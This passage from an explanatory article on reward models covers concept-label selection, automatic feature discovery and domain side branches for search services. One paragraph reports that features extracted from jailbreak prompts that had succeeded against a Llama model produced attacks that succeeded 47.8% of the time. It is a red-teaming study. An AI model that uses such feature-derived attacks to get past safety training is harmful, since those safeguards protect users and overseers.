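|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

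In the first row, both versions give each answer a 50% chance, so neither answer would favour one version over the other. In the last row, the two versions make confident predictions that conflict, so a label would show which is probably right. Laguna and colleagues print the formula with the subtraction reversed, so its value can never be positive. Choosing the highest value would then select the least useful labels, so this is presumably a misprint.

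Over five runs, this method improved concept accuracy fastest. Choosing the labels with the highest predicted variance made little difference. The second-best method also considered how much each concept affected the reward.

The experiment reports the number of labels used rather than their cost, and GPT-4o supplied all of them. A human annotator would have to read the prompt and both responses before judging even one concept. Suppose reading takes three minutes and each judgement takes ten seconds. In each round, the team selected 320 combinations of a response pair and a concept. Labelling them would take about 17 hours if each came from a different pair, while labelling all ten concepts for 32 pairs would produce the same number of labels in about 2.5 hours. The selected labels would then have to be nearly seven times as useful to justify the extra time.

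The method also stopped helping when Laguna and colleagues replaced the Llama 2 backbone with Llama 3 8B, and extra concept labels brought little or no improvement. They suspect that the newer model was trained on UltraFeedback. A more capable backbone might also represent qualities such as helpfulness clearly enough to need few labels. Either way, a developer with a recent backbone should check that more labels help before paying to select them.

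### Finding features automatically

*Dataset Featurization* automates the earlier step of choosing which features to rate. Bravansky and colleagues compared their automatically chosen features with the 14 that Go and colleagues used. In the table, the number before each slash is accuracy on preference pairs, and the number after it is how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the selected response to a random one.

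| Features | HH-RLHF | SHP |
|---|---|---|
| 14 chosen by experts | 68.9% / 81% | 65.9% / 56.2% |
| 5 automatic | 63.6% / 83% | 61.9% / 65.1% |
| 14 automatic | 65.5% / 82% | 65.8% / 68.5% |
| 50 automatic | 68.1% / 80% | 67.9% / 55% |

Accuracy with 50 automatic features is about the same as with the expert list, slightly lower on one dataset and higher on the other. Adding features raises accuracy but not the win rate, which falls by 13.5 points on SHP when the number of features increases from 14 to 50.

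The saving is doubtful, because an expert can write 13 questions quickly, while the search takes a lot of computation. With 1,000 responses, the pipeline keeps 1,000 candidate features, and GPT-4o checks ten at a time on every response, or about 100,000 calls. Scoring each response afterwards also takes more than three times as many ratings, because the model uses 50 features instead of 14.

Automatic search makes more sense when nobody knows what is going wrong. In a separate experiment, Bravansky and colleagues took 5,000 prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training and kept the 536 that had worked on a Llama model. Attacks based on the 20 features they found in this subset succeeded against that model 47.8% of the time, compared with 44.7% for features from unfiltered prompts. A developer could similarly run the search on responses that a reward model had misjudged, and use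 the results to decide which branch or attribute to add. This would automate the sorting that Liu and colleagues did by hand.

### Services with one subject and changing facts

Search and recommendation services probably have the most to gain from side branches. Their responses concern one domain, so the same faults recur often enough to justify a dedicated model, and their staff already know which qualities matter, such as relevance and timeliness. A general-purpose assistant's faults are spread over many more subjects, so its developers would need more branches or much broader ones. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that each branch requires domain knowledge and extensive tuning.

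These services also allow the data behind a branch to be changed without changing the branch itself, which is the one kind of repair that may need no retraining. The product database behind the entity branch updates every hour. If a shop starts selling a waterproof version of some earphones, the branch can pass this fact to the scorer in the same short format and familiar wording as before. A scalar model would need retraining to learn the same fact. Liu and colleagues don't measure how much the updates improve accuracy.
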